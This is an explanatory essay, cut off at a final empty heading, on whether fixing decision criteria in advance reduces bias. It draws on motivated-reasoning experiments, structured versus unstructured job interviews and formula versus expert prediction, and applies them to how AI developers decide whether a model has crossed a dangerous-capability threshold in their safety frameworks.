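# Does Fixing Decision Criteria in Advance Reduce Bias? Evidence from Organizations and Its Bearing on AI Risk Thresholds

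## What can be fixed before a decision, and what bias means

When an AI developer finishes training a model, someone at the company has to decide whether the model can do something dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Often the test results conflict, the experts who ran the tests disagree, and a launch depends on the answer. The company can weigh all the evidence together and reach a single overall verdict, which is known as holistic judgment. Or it can decide beforehand what evidence will count and how much, then apply those criteria to the test results. Organizations have faced the same choice for far longer in hiring, medicine, research and banking, and much of the evidence on whether fixing criteria in advance reduces bias comes from those fields.

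Many leading AI developers have promised, at least on paper, to fix some of their decision criteria in advance. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. It sets out if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold (a level of dangerous capability described in advance), the developer adds certain protections or holds the model back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, its developer must tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

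Most of these commitments are voluntary, but the law has begun to rely on them. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A threshold call is the decision whether a particular model has reached a threshold. Anthropic has made several since 2025, and OpenAI has also made some, including one on its model GPT-6 Astra.

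### Five things an organization can fix

"Deciding in advance" covers at least five acts, and an organization can do some without the others. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| What to fix | What it settles | Example: a threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which qualities or facts count | Help with planning an attack; help with laboratory work |
| Measurement | How to score each criterion | Novices attempt set tasks with and without the model, and graders score them blind |
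| Weights | How much each criterion counts | Laboratory help counts twice as much as planning help |
| Cutoff | The score at which the verdict changes | 55 out of 100 |
| Action | What the organization does then | No release until outside testers have failed to break the safeguards |

An organization that fixes the first four and allows no exceptions decides by a mechanical rule, so the same inputs give the same answer whoever applies it. Few real procedures go that far. A company may put the same questions to every job candidate and still let the interviewer decide on an overall impression. This fixes part of the measurement but leaves the weights and the cutoff open. A surgical checklist fixes actions and may involve no score. Researchers call many such arrangements "structure", but a study in which structure improved decisions is evidence only for the parts that were fixed. Anyone applying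 the finding to another field needs to know which parts those were.

Frontier safety frameworks are uneven in the same way. Nearly all of them name criteria, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous behaviour, but the cutoffs vary far more. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, the developers xAI and Magic tied thresholds to scores on benchmarks (standardized tests). OpenAI defined the higher of its two levels, Critical, in words, as a capability that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm.

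Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most companies qualified even major steps, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they tended to promise to develop protections later instead of naming them now. The scores cover what companies wrote down, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice.

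### Bias and noise

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. Noise is scatter among judgments that ought to agree, as when two reviewers read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. A scale that always shows two kilos too few is biased, while one that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it is noisy.

The two add up in a simple way. Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, and each person's error is the estimate minus the true value. The bias is the average of those errors, and the noise is their standard deviation, roughly how far a typical error lies from the average one. Then

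mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where the mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. To see why, write each error as *b* + *d*, with *b* for the bias and *d* for that person's distance from it. The square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Average this over everyone and the middle term disappears, because the distances sum to zero. What remains is *b*² plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared.

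Suppose a model's true level of dangerous capability is 60 on a scale of 100, and five reviewers look at the test results and rate it 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Their errors are −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0, so the bias is −10, meaning that they underrate the danger by ten points on average. The mean squared error is 150, of which the bias contributes 100 and the noise 50. The company then replaces the reviewers with a scoring rule that turns these same results into 50 every time, perhaps because its author copied the average reviewer's weights. This removes the noise and cuts the mean squared error by a third, to 100, but leaves the bias at −10.

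That is an improvement by the usual measure, but it can make a yes-or-no threshold decision worse. If the cutoff is 55, the model is over the line, and two of the five reviewers would have said so, but the rule always puts it under. A company that picked one reviewer at random had a 40% chance of the right answer, and with the rule it has no chance. If the bias had been only −4, the rule would have given 56, and removing the noise would have made every verdict correct. Whether consistency helps therefore depends on how large the bias is compared with the distance between the truth and the cutoff, and a company making a threshold decision knows neither.

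Noise is also easier to detect than bias. A company can give five people the same file and measure how much their judgments differ without knowing who is right. To measure bias, it needs the true answer, which may never be known for a catastrophic risk. Without it, the company can compare people who have the same evidence but want different answers, which is how psychologists have studied the kind of bias that a launch decision encourages.

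### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence so that it supports the conclusion one wants. Most later work builds on the account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to get the right answer, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and standards that favour that conclusion. They feel objective throughout, and do not notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer.

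An experiment by Kunda and William Klein shows this process. Participants expected to play a history trivia game and watched another player get a perfect score on a sample of questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected him as a partner. His prospective opponents could not dismiss a perfect score and still rated him above average, but they changed the standard they judged him by. They rated the average student's knowledge higher and thought luck played a larger part in the game.

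People can bend standards of evidence too. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, citing small samples or missing controls, complaints any competent reviewer might make. In a follow-up published in 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be objective had no effect, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite eliminated the difference between the sides. This remedy resembles fixing criteria early, since both make people judge a test's quality apart from its result.

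One objection is that people may only be reasoning from what they already believed. Someone with good grounds for thinking punishment deters has some reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite. Kunda conceded that many of the experiments could be explained this way and relied on a few that tried to rule this out. In one, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little by an article on the dangers of caffeine for women. Heavy and light drinkers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the danger as mild.

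Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still list among the open questions how to tell motivated reasoning from other processes. They also ask whether a material incentive is enough to trigger it or whether a person's self-image must be at stake. Staff at an AI company may well have both a financial interest in a launch and an image of themselves as the careful ones.

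Taking more care may not solve the problem. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, which Kunda also reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer errors of haste, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Learning of it after seeing the evidence but before giving a judgment had no effect. This is fair evidence that timing matters, although the experimenters varied the timing of accountability, not of any of the five items in the table. The participants also had no reason to prefer one answer. Kunda suspected that when people do have a preferred answer, a strong wish to be accurate might increase their bias, because thinking harder produces better justifications. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this.

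The wording of the question may also matter. Kunda raised the possibility that a motive only leads people to ask whether what they want is true, and that they then look for confirming instances, as people ordinarily do when testing any idea. If so, a committee that asks whether a model is safe to release will recall different facts from one that asks whether it has crossed the threshold. A developer can also decide in advance what to do if neither question gets a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

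### Vague facts and tempting reasons

If people believe only what they can justify, their bias should grow when there is more room for justification. Hsee (1996) tested this in *Elastic Justification*. He distinguished justifiable factors, which a judge thinks ought to count, from unjustifiable ones, which the judge would like to count but knows should not. He predicted that an unjustifiable factor would sway the judgment more when the justifiable ones were "elastic", or ambiguous. Two studies in different settings found this effect and suggested that people may have been justifying the judgment to themselves. In a decision about whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold, the launch date is an unjustifiable factor. It can sway the decision much more when the finding is "moderate uplift, with caveats" than when it is a test score of 71 against a cutoff of 55.

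The same pattern appears when people report to others. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) describes four experiments in which people had a motive to distort the values they reported. How much they distorted them depended on how vague their private information was, so they were not purely opportunistic.

Even when every fact is clear, people can shift the weight they give a consideration to suit their own preferences. Ridout (2020) describes an experiment by Christine Exley in which people chose between money for themselves and donations to a charity, with some of the amounts certain and others random. Participants counted risk against the donation when the donation was the riskier option, but favoured risk when their own payment was riskier. Ridout's explanation is that people limit themselves to choices that good and reasonable people could make, and let their own preference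 decide where such people would disagree. A release committee is in the same position when experts disagree about how much weight to give a laboratory trial relative to a written test.

Advance criteria are supposed to remove this room for interpretation, and one result in Kunda's review bears on whether they do. People tend to rate themselves above average, especially on ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which they can define in their own favor. David Dunning and colleagues found that fixing the criterion, by giving participants a specific definition to use, reduced this tendency. The tendency may not have disappeared, and rating one's own sensitivity is very different from making a corporate decision.

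More evidence does not replace that kind of precision. In another experiment that Kunda discusses, men who expected to go on a date with a woman rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting, although the prospect of a date had raised ratings in earlier studies. These men had been told little beyond her tastes in food and colours, and Kunda suggests that they had too little material to build a flattering case. By the same reasoning, a committee that wants to launch may find more to support its case in a long evaluation report with dozens of tests than in a short one.

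Fixing a criterion early does not by itself remove the room for bias. If a developer commits a year ahead to act when a model gives "meaningful" help to novices, people who by then have a launch to consider will still decide what counts as meaningful. A precise cutoff can also be biased if the people who set it already know roughly how the next model will score and want it to pass. But precision makes a later retreat easier to see. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason for companies to state outright how much risk they accept, because outsiders can then tell if a company weakens its standard.

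## Structured and unstructured job interviews

Hiring is a natural source of evidence on criteria fixed in advance, because employers fill many similar jobs and later see how the people they chose perform. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful at the time, may ask candidates different questions, and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the employer writes the questions, and usually the scoring rules, before meeting any candidates.

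### What a structured interview fixes

Suppose a company is hiring for its complaints desk. It starts with a job analysis, a study of what the work involves, and learns that staff spend much of the day calming angry customers. It then writes a question about a time when the candidate dealt with an angry customer, and the interviewer asks every candidate that question in the same words. The interviewer scores each answer before asking the next question, using an anchored rating scale. The scale describes poor, fair and excellent answers, so that a 2 means the same for the tenth candidate as for the first.

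The job analysis sets the criteria, and the shared questions and scales set much of the measurement, but the weights are often not fixed in advance. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, checked 104 interviews described in publications from 1997 to 2010 against a list of 15 components of structure. The average interview had about six, so two "structured" interviews can have few components in common. Roughly three-quarters asked everyone the same questions, and about seven in ten scored each answer separately. Only 27% limited follow-up questions, and only 11% combined the scores statistically instead of leaving that to someone's judgment.

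Candidates can interpret the same fixed question differently. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, point out that one candidate may answer the question about angry customers by describing a typical day, and another by describing the best day of their career. People's typical performance correlates only weakly with their best performance, so the same question may measure different things in different people. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest asking for an occasion when the candidate was particularly effective.

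Interviewers also depart from the structured format. Many begin with small talk to put the candidate at ease. Levashina and colleagues describe a study in which first impressions formed during small talk were related to both ratings in mock interviews and real job offers. They suggest limiting or standardizing the small talk, and recording interviews to hold interviewers accountable for how they conduct them.

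### How well interviews predict performance

Researchers judge an interview by its validity, which here means the correlation between candidates' interview ratings and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the ratings don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff, and its figures were the standard for about 25 years. It put the validity of structured interviews at .51 and that of unstructured ones at .38. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered these estimates to .42 and .19. Estimates for most other methods fell too, and structured interviews now ranked first, ahead of tests of job knowledge and of general mental ability. *Revisiting the design of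 selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the revision for practitioners.

The revision concerns a problem called restriction of range. An employer can observe job performance only among the people it hires, who are more alike than the people who applied. A correlation calculated among employees therefore tends to understate how well a hiring method would predict applicants' performance. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

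Statisticians can correct for this if they know how much wider the applicants' scores spread. In the simplest case, where the employer hired on the score itself,

corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among the people hired and *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If *r* is .25 and the applicants' scores spread one and a half times as widely, the corrected figure is .36. If they spread only 5% more widely, it is .26. The estimate of *U* therefore matters a great deal.

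Most studies do not report how widely applicants' scores were spread. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually took the average correction from the few studies that did report it and applied it to the rest. In most of those few, the employer had used the method to hire people, which can greatly narrow the spread of scores among those hired. In about 80% of the studies, however, researchers tried the method on current employees whom the company had hired on other grounds. Sackett and colleagues calculated that these employees' scores would usually spread almost as widely as applicants' scores, so the old practice applied a large correction to studies that needed a small one. They recommend making no correction without a sound basis for estimating it, even if the result is then slightly too low.

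The revision widened the gap between the two kinds of interview from .13 to .23. The correction may not account for all of the increase, because some of the revised figures in the ranking also draw on newer data.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed this argument. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, they set out conditions under which restriction of range can be large among current employees too. In *A reply to commentaries* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues agreed that such conditions exist but thought them uncommon. They also pointed to a 1984 meta-analysis that other critics had cited against them. It found that mental ability tests had an average validity of .34 among current employees but .26 where employers had used the test to hire, as one would expect if hiring on a test narrows the range of its scores.

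Much of this dispute concerns ability tests, and it affects the size of the interview figures more than their order. If the critics are right, both kinds of interview predict better than the revised figures suggest. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) had earlier questioned whether structured interviews are more valid at all, using newer corrections for restriction of range and for publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results are less likely to be published. However, Levashina and colleagues counted twelve meta-analyses, all of which favoured structure. These probably share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations, but the evidence on balance still favours structure.

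Structured interviews also vary widely in validity. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% have validities between .18 and .66. About one in ten therefore falls below .18, which is slightly below the average for unstructured interviews. Huffcutt and Murphy suspect that the choice of components explains part of this variation, but researchers know little about which components matter most.

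Standardization may not produce the whole advantage of structured interviews. Structured and unstructured interviews also tend to measure different qualities, and Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, cite an earlier meta-analysis that attributed part of the advantage to this. An interviewer with no plan may mostly learn whether a candidate is pleasant to talk to, while a job analysis directs attention to what the work requires. The revised ranking fits this explanation, since the methods at the top are mostly those that employers tailor to a particular job. If this explanation is right, some of the advantage comes from choosing better criteria, and an employer that asked everyone the same badly chosen questions would gain less.

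### What the figures mean for two candidates

A correlation of .42 is hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a way to turn it into a probability. Take two candidates at random. The chance that the one with the higher rating also performs better is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. With *r* = 0 the chance is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and with *r* = 1 it is 100%.

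The formula assumes that ratings and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. Let *X* be the difference between the two candidates' ratings and *Y* the difference between their later performance, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Then *Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* represents everything the interview missed and is independent of *X*. If *X* and *Z* are plotted as coordinates, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The interview ranks the candidates in the wrong order when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs. This happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*), which together cover arccos(*r*)/π of all directions. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula.

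| | Validity, 1998 | Chance of ranking two candidates correctly | Validity, 2022 | Chance of ranking two candidates correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | 67% | .42 | 64% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | 62% | .19 | 56% |

On the revised figures, an employer choosing one person from each of a hundred such pairs would pick the better performer about 64 times with a structured interview, 56 times with an unstructured one and 50 times with a coin toss. Structure yields about eight more correct choices per hundred, up from five on the older figures. This matters to a company that hires thousands of people, but a single manager would hardly notice it. A good structured interview predicts job performance about as well as a father's height predicts his son's. *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) uses data that Karl Pearson published in 1896,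 in which the correlation between those heights was .40, so if one man is taller than another, there is a 63% chance that his son is taller than the other man's son.

These percentages apply to randomly chosen pairs. Choosing between two finalists with nearly equal interview ratings is much closer to a coin toss. The validities also correct for unreliability in supervisors' ratings, so a company that checked its choices against actual ratings would find it had chosen correctly somewhat less often.

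### When an interview makes prediction worse

A validity of .19 still suggests that an unstructured interview is better than nothing. But employers usually also have a CV, grades or test scores, and the interview may lead them to make worse use of these.

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. After medical school and a year of further training, their academic performance, clinical performance and dropout rate did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had chosen first. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) retells this case and then tests whether an interview can do harm.

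In the first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a particular term. When they made the prediction, they knew the student's courses and earlier grade average, and the experimenters had told them that earlier grades were the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grade average of a second student, whom they had not interviewed, using the same kind of background information.

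The predictions correlated .61 with the actual grades when there was no interview and only .31 when there was. Earlier grades on their own correlated .65, so the interviewers would have predicted better by using those grades alone. Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of good information.

In one group, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break halfway through the interview, the student secretly stopped answering truthfully. Instead, the student answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, the last two words of "Do you study every night?" begin with E and N, which are in different halves, so the student would answer no regardless of their study habits.

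Some interviewees worried that their interview would collapse, but none of the interviews did. The interviewers rated on a four-point scale whether the interview had given them valuable information. Those who got random answers averaged 3.31, those who got honest answers to the same kind of question averaged 3.00, and those who could ask anything averaged 3.12. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The interviewers who got random answers also made predictions that were no less accurate than the others'. This shows how little information people need to form a coherent picture. The interviewers had no reason to want a particular answer, so this is not motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, but someone with a preferred answer would have at least as much freedom to form a picture that fits it.

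The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that people make sense of anything. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (a correlation of .28) and without one (.26). When Dana and colleagues pooled the two experiments, predictions were still better without interviews, but the first experiment involved only seven different grade averages and the second only eight, so one or two unusual interviewees can change a correlation considerably. Even the correlation between earlier grades and the outcome fell from .65 in the first experiment to .37 in the second.

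The dilution explanation is also in doubt. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, asked 796 people to predict grade averages from useful information, either alone or with irrelevant details added. The preregistered study found no dilution effect. Participants did not conduct interviews, so a live conversation may still distract people in a way that a few extra facts do not. For now, the safer conclusion is that an unstructured interview often adds little to good background information and may sometimes make predictions worse.

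People seem to expect the opposite. In the second experiment, Dana and colleagues told participants that half of the recorded interviews were random, and 19 of the 32 who had watched a random one still thought it was genuine. In a third study, they described the set-up to 169 students and asked which kind of interview would lead to the most accurate predictions. More than half ranked no interview last, and 57% thought even a random interview would be better than none.

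### Bias between groups

Validity is a poor measure of bias because it is a correlation, which a constant error does not change. If an interviewer marks every candidate ten points too low, their order and the validity stay the same. If the interviewer marks only one group too low, the validity may fall slightly, but the figure does not show which group was marked down. Researchers therefore study bias in interviews separately, usually by comparing the average ratings of different groups.

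Levashina and colleagues review a 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth. Interviewers rated White candidates slightly higher than Black and Hispanic candidates, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was .32 standard deviations in interviews with little structure and .23 in highly structured ones, so structure narrowed the gap but most of it remained. At these sizes, a randomly chosen White candidate would outscore a randomly chosen Black candidate about 59 times in 100 in interviews with little structure and 56 times in 100 in highly structured ones.

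A gap in ratings is not necessarily bias as defined earlier, since identifying bias requires knowing the true value. Two groups of applicants may differ in experience or training, and an unbiased interviewer would then rate them differently. Equal average ratings could also hide a bias if one group was better qualified. The comparison between structured and unstructured interviews does suggest that something that varies with structure affects the gap.

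Levashina and colleagues added their own meta-analysis of interviews with at least some structure. In 11 studies from before 1996, women and members of racial minorities received ratings .20 standard deviations lower than other candidates. In ten later studies, the difference had disappeared (it was .02 in the other direction). The later interviews did not have more components of structure, but the earlier studies had more often asked interviewers to rate candidates once, at the end, instead of after each answer. By the end, an interviewer has already formed an overall impression, which can influence every score. This explanation is tentative because Levashina and colleagues looked for one after seeing the results, and much else about hiring changed over those decades. Three studies also supplied more than 99% of the candidates in the later group, although the meta-analysis limited the weight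 of any one study.

Structure also reduces the effect of self-presentation on ratings. In a 2009 meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues describe, the correlation between candidates' ratings and verbal tactics such as self-promotion or flattery was .27 in interviews with little structure and .17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics such as smiling and eye contact, the correlations were .40 and .30. Such skills may be part of what an employer needs in a salesperson. Huffcutt and Murphy give the contrasting example of a tax accountant who knows the work thoroughly but seems a little distant, and who loses the job to someone livelier and less able. A scoring scale makes this less likely, but interviewers still have to judge how good each answer was, and fluent answers tend to sound better.

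A 2004 study by Eugene Kutcher and Jennifer Bragger, which Levashina and colleagues also review, provides the most direct evidence on which parts of structure matter. It found that structuring the questions alone reduced bias against overweight applicants, and that structuring both the questions and the scoring eliminated it.

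## Combining evidence by formula or by expert judgment

Even when an interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores each answer separately, someone has to turn the scores into a decision. Most employers leave this step to judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl examined this step in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, asking whether an expert or a fixed formula predicts better from the same information.

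*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Meehl's review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by formulas with predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only some of the information that the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

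Making a prediction requires deciding what to look for, recording it, and combining the results. Meehl's question concerns only the last step, and experts may be very good at the others. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors scored several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated how severe each case was overall. All the patients died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. Einhorn also combined the feature scores by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a set of measurements best predicts an outcome. The combined scores did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed relevant features but made poor use of them in their overall ratings.

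Structured and unstructured interviews differ in several ways, but in Meehl's comparison the expert and the formula start from the same criteria and measurements and differ mainly in whether the weights are fixed. The comparison is therefore fairly direct evidence on the effect of fixing weights, one of the five things an organization can settle in advance.

### How often formulas win

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the experts. Formulas did not usually beat experts, since nearly half the studies were ties, but an organization that always used a formula would seldom have lost accuracy. When the two are equally accurate,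 the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. With one partial exception, it included only comparisons in which the formula had no information that the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more. Expert judgments of candidates correlated .28 with later job performance, compared with .44 for formulas. For grade averages, the correlations were .48 for experts and .58 for formulas.

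The formulas' figures depend on a correction for how the weights were fitted. Weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance features of that group, so they predict less well for the next one. The .44 is for weights as good as unlimited data would allow. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that the figure would be .40 if an employer fitted the weights once and applied them to new candidates. Dunlap's formula for pairs of candidates implies that this employer would pick the better performer 63 times in 100, compared with 59 for the experts.

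Under this stricter estimate, the formula does no better or worse than the experts on two of the five outcomes. One is career advancement, where both methods have a correlation of .36, and the other is a mixture of academic outcomes other than grades. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception was a study of 38 graduate students.

### Why experts do worse

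The main reason seems to be that experts weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, he built a model from the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments, then used it to make the predictions. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. A model of this kind contains no knowledge that the psychologist lacks, but it applies the psychologist's usual weights every time.

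A little algebra shows how much inconsistency can cost. Write a judgment *J* as *P* + *D*, where *P* is the score that the judge's usual weights would give and *D* is the judge's deviation from it in a particular case. If the deviations are unrelated to *P* and to the outcome *Y*, then

corr(*J*, *Y*) = corr(*P*, *Y*) × corr(*J*, *P*)

because the deviations widen the spread of the judgments and add nothing to their covariance with the outcome. The last term measures consistency, and is 1 for someone who never deviates. In another study that Dawes describes, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. Their predictions had an average validity of .33, and the models of them averaged .50. If the deviations were pure noise, the students' consistency was about .66, and it cost them a third of the accuracy they could have had.

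Deviations can reflect insight as well as noise. A judge who gives one candidate's work history extra weight may have noticed something real, and a model that left out that extra weight would then do worse than the judge. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis in which Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth looked for such insight across many studies and found that there was usually very little or none.

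However, this is mostly evidence about noise, because correlations do not reveal a constant bias, and a formula fitted to a person's judgments can reproduce that person's bias. Fixed weights stop people from changing how much a consideration counts to suit the answer they want, but whoever scores the inputs can still skew the scores. Kahneman and Klein consider bank lending a success on this point. They say that formulas using objective data have replaced loan officers' impressions and made decisions less subject to improper influence from race or gender, but they give no figures.

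### Equal weights

Dawes found that lacking the data to calculate weights matters less than an organization might expect. He asks readers to compare two applicants to graduate school, one with 750 on an admissions test and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. If the raw numbers were added, the test score would determine who ranked higher, because it runs in the hundreds. One therefore first standardizes each measure by subtracting the applicants' average and dividing by the standard deviation.

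Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant then gets 1.33 for the test and −0.80 for grades, a total of 0.53. The second gets 0.40 and 0.80, a total of 1.20, and so ranks higher.

Suppose the test should count twice as much as grades. The first applicant should then have won, by 1.87 to 1.60, so equal weights picked the wrong person. But the two applicants were close. If test scores and grades are uncorrelated and normally distributed, equal weights and the correct weights rank 90% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order. The next table shows the effect on validity, assuming the correct weights would give .50.

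| Scoring rule | Validity |
|---|---|
| Test counts double (the correct weights) | .50 |
| Equal weights | .47 |
| Grades count double | .40 |
| Equal weights, with an irrelevant third measure added | .39 |
| Test minus grades | .16 |

Each figure is .50 multiplied by the correlation between that rule and the correct one, which for equal weights is 3/√10, or about .95. Getting the weights somewhat wrong reduces accuracy only a little. Adding a measure unrelated to the outcome reduces it more, and counting a relevant one in the wrong direction ruins the prediction. Equal weights therefore work only if someone knows which measures matter and whether more of each is better or worse, which Dawes thinks experts judge well.

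His real data show the same pattern. The results for random weights in the next table are averages over thousands of formulas that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated at random, fixing only the direction of each measure.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 psychologists) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
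| Grades (80 Illinois students) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades (41 Oregon students) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, so the judges' views on the relative importance of each measure added little. Equal weights also beat fitted ones except in the first row. Dawes attributes this to fitted weights being unstable unless there are some 15 or 20 cases for each measure. Goldberg's study had 861 patients and 11 measures, while both studies of grades used the same 90 students and 10 measures.

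The last row is less reliable than the others. The committee's .19 is based on only 23 students, all of whom it had admitted, so restriction of range probably makes the comparison unfair to the committee.

Critics often object that such studies tested the wrong experts. Dawes replies that only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists and none of the Illinois students beat equal weights, and that none of the psychologists beat the fitted formula. The best expert performance he found was by 43 bank loan officers, who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled the financial measures and reanalysed the data, most of the models beat the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

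Equal weights can also settle a dispute about values. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a bullet with more stopping power, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria alone. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that the experts rated better than the existing one on both stopping power and injury, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that any set of weights would have picked one of eight bullets that no other bullet beat on every criterion. Much of the success therefore came from fixing the criteria and having the experts rate the bullets separately from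 the dispute.

### The broken leg

Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though he knew of no clinician who had outperformed the formula. People find obvious errors hard to tolerate, and they are sometimes right to override a formula that makes them.

Meehl described the clearest case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him at home. An interviewer's sense that a low-scoring candidate has unusual drive is a much weaker reason for an override, because drive is hard to check and its effect on performance is uncertain.

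An override also has to meet a higher standard than it may seem. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 700 of 1,000 cases, and an expert overrides it in 200. If the expert chose those cases at random, about 60 overrides would correct an error and 140 would spoil a right answer, leaving 620 correct. To break even, half of the overrides must fall on errors, although only 30% of the formula's answers are wrong. With a formula that is right 95% of the time, the expert must still be right in half of the overrides, and only one answer in 20 needs correcting. (If one kind of error is much more costly than the other, the break-even point moves.)

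### When to trust an expert's intuition

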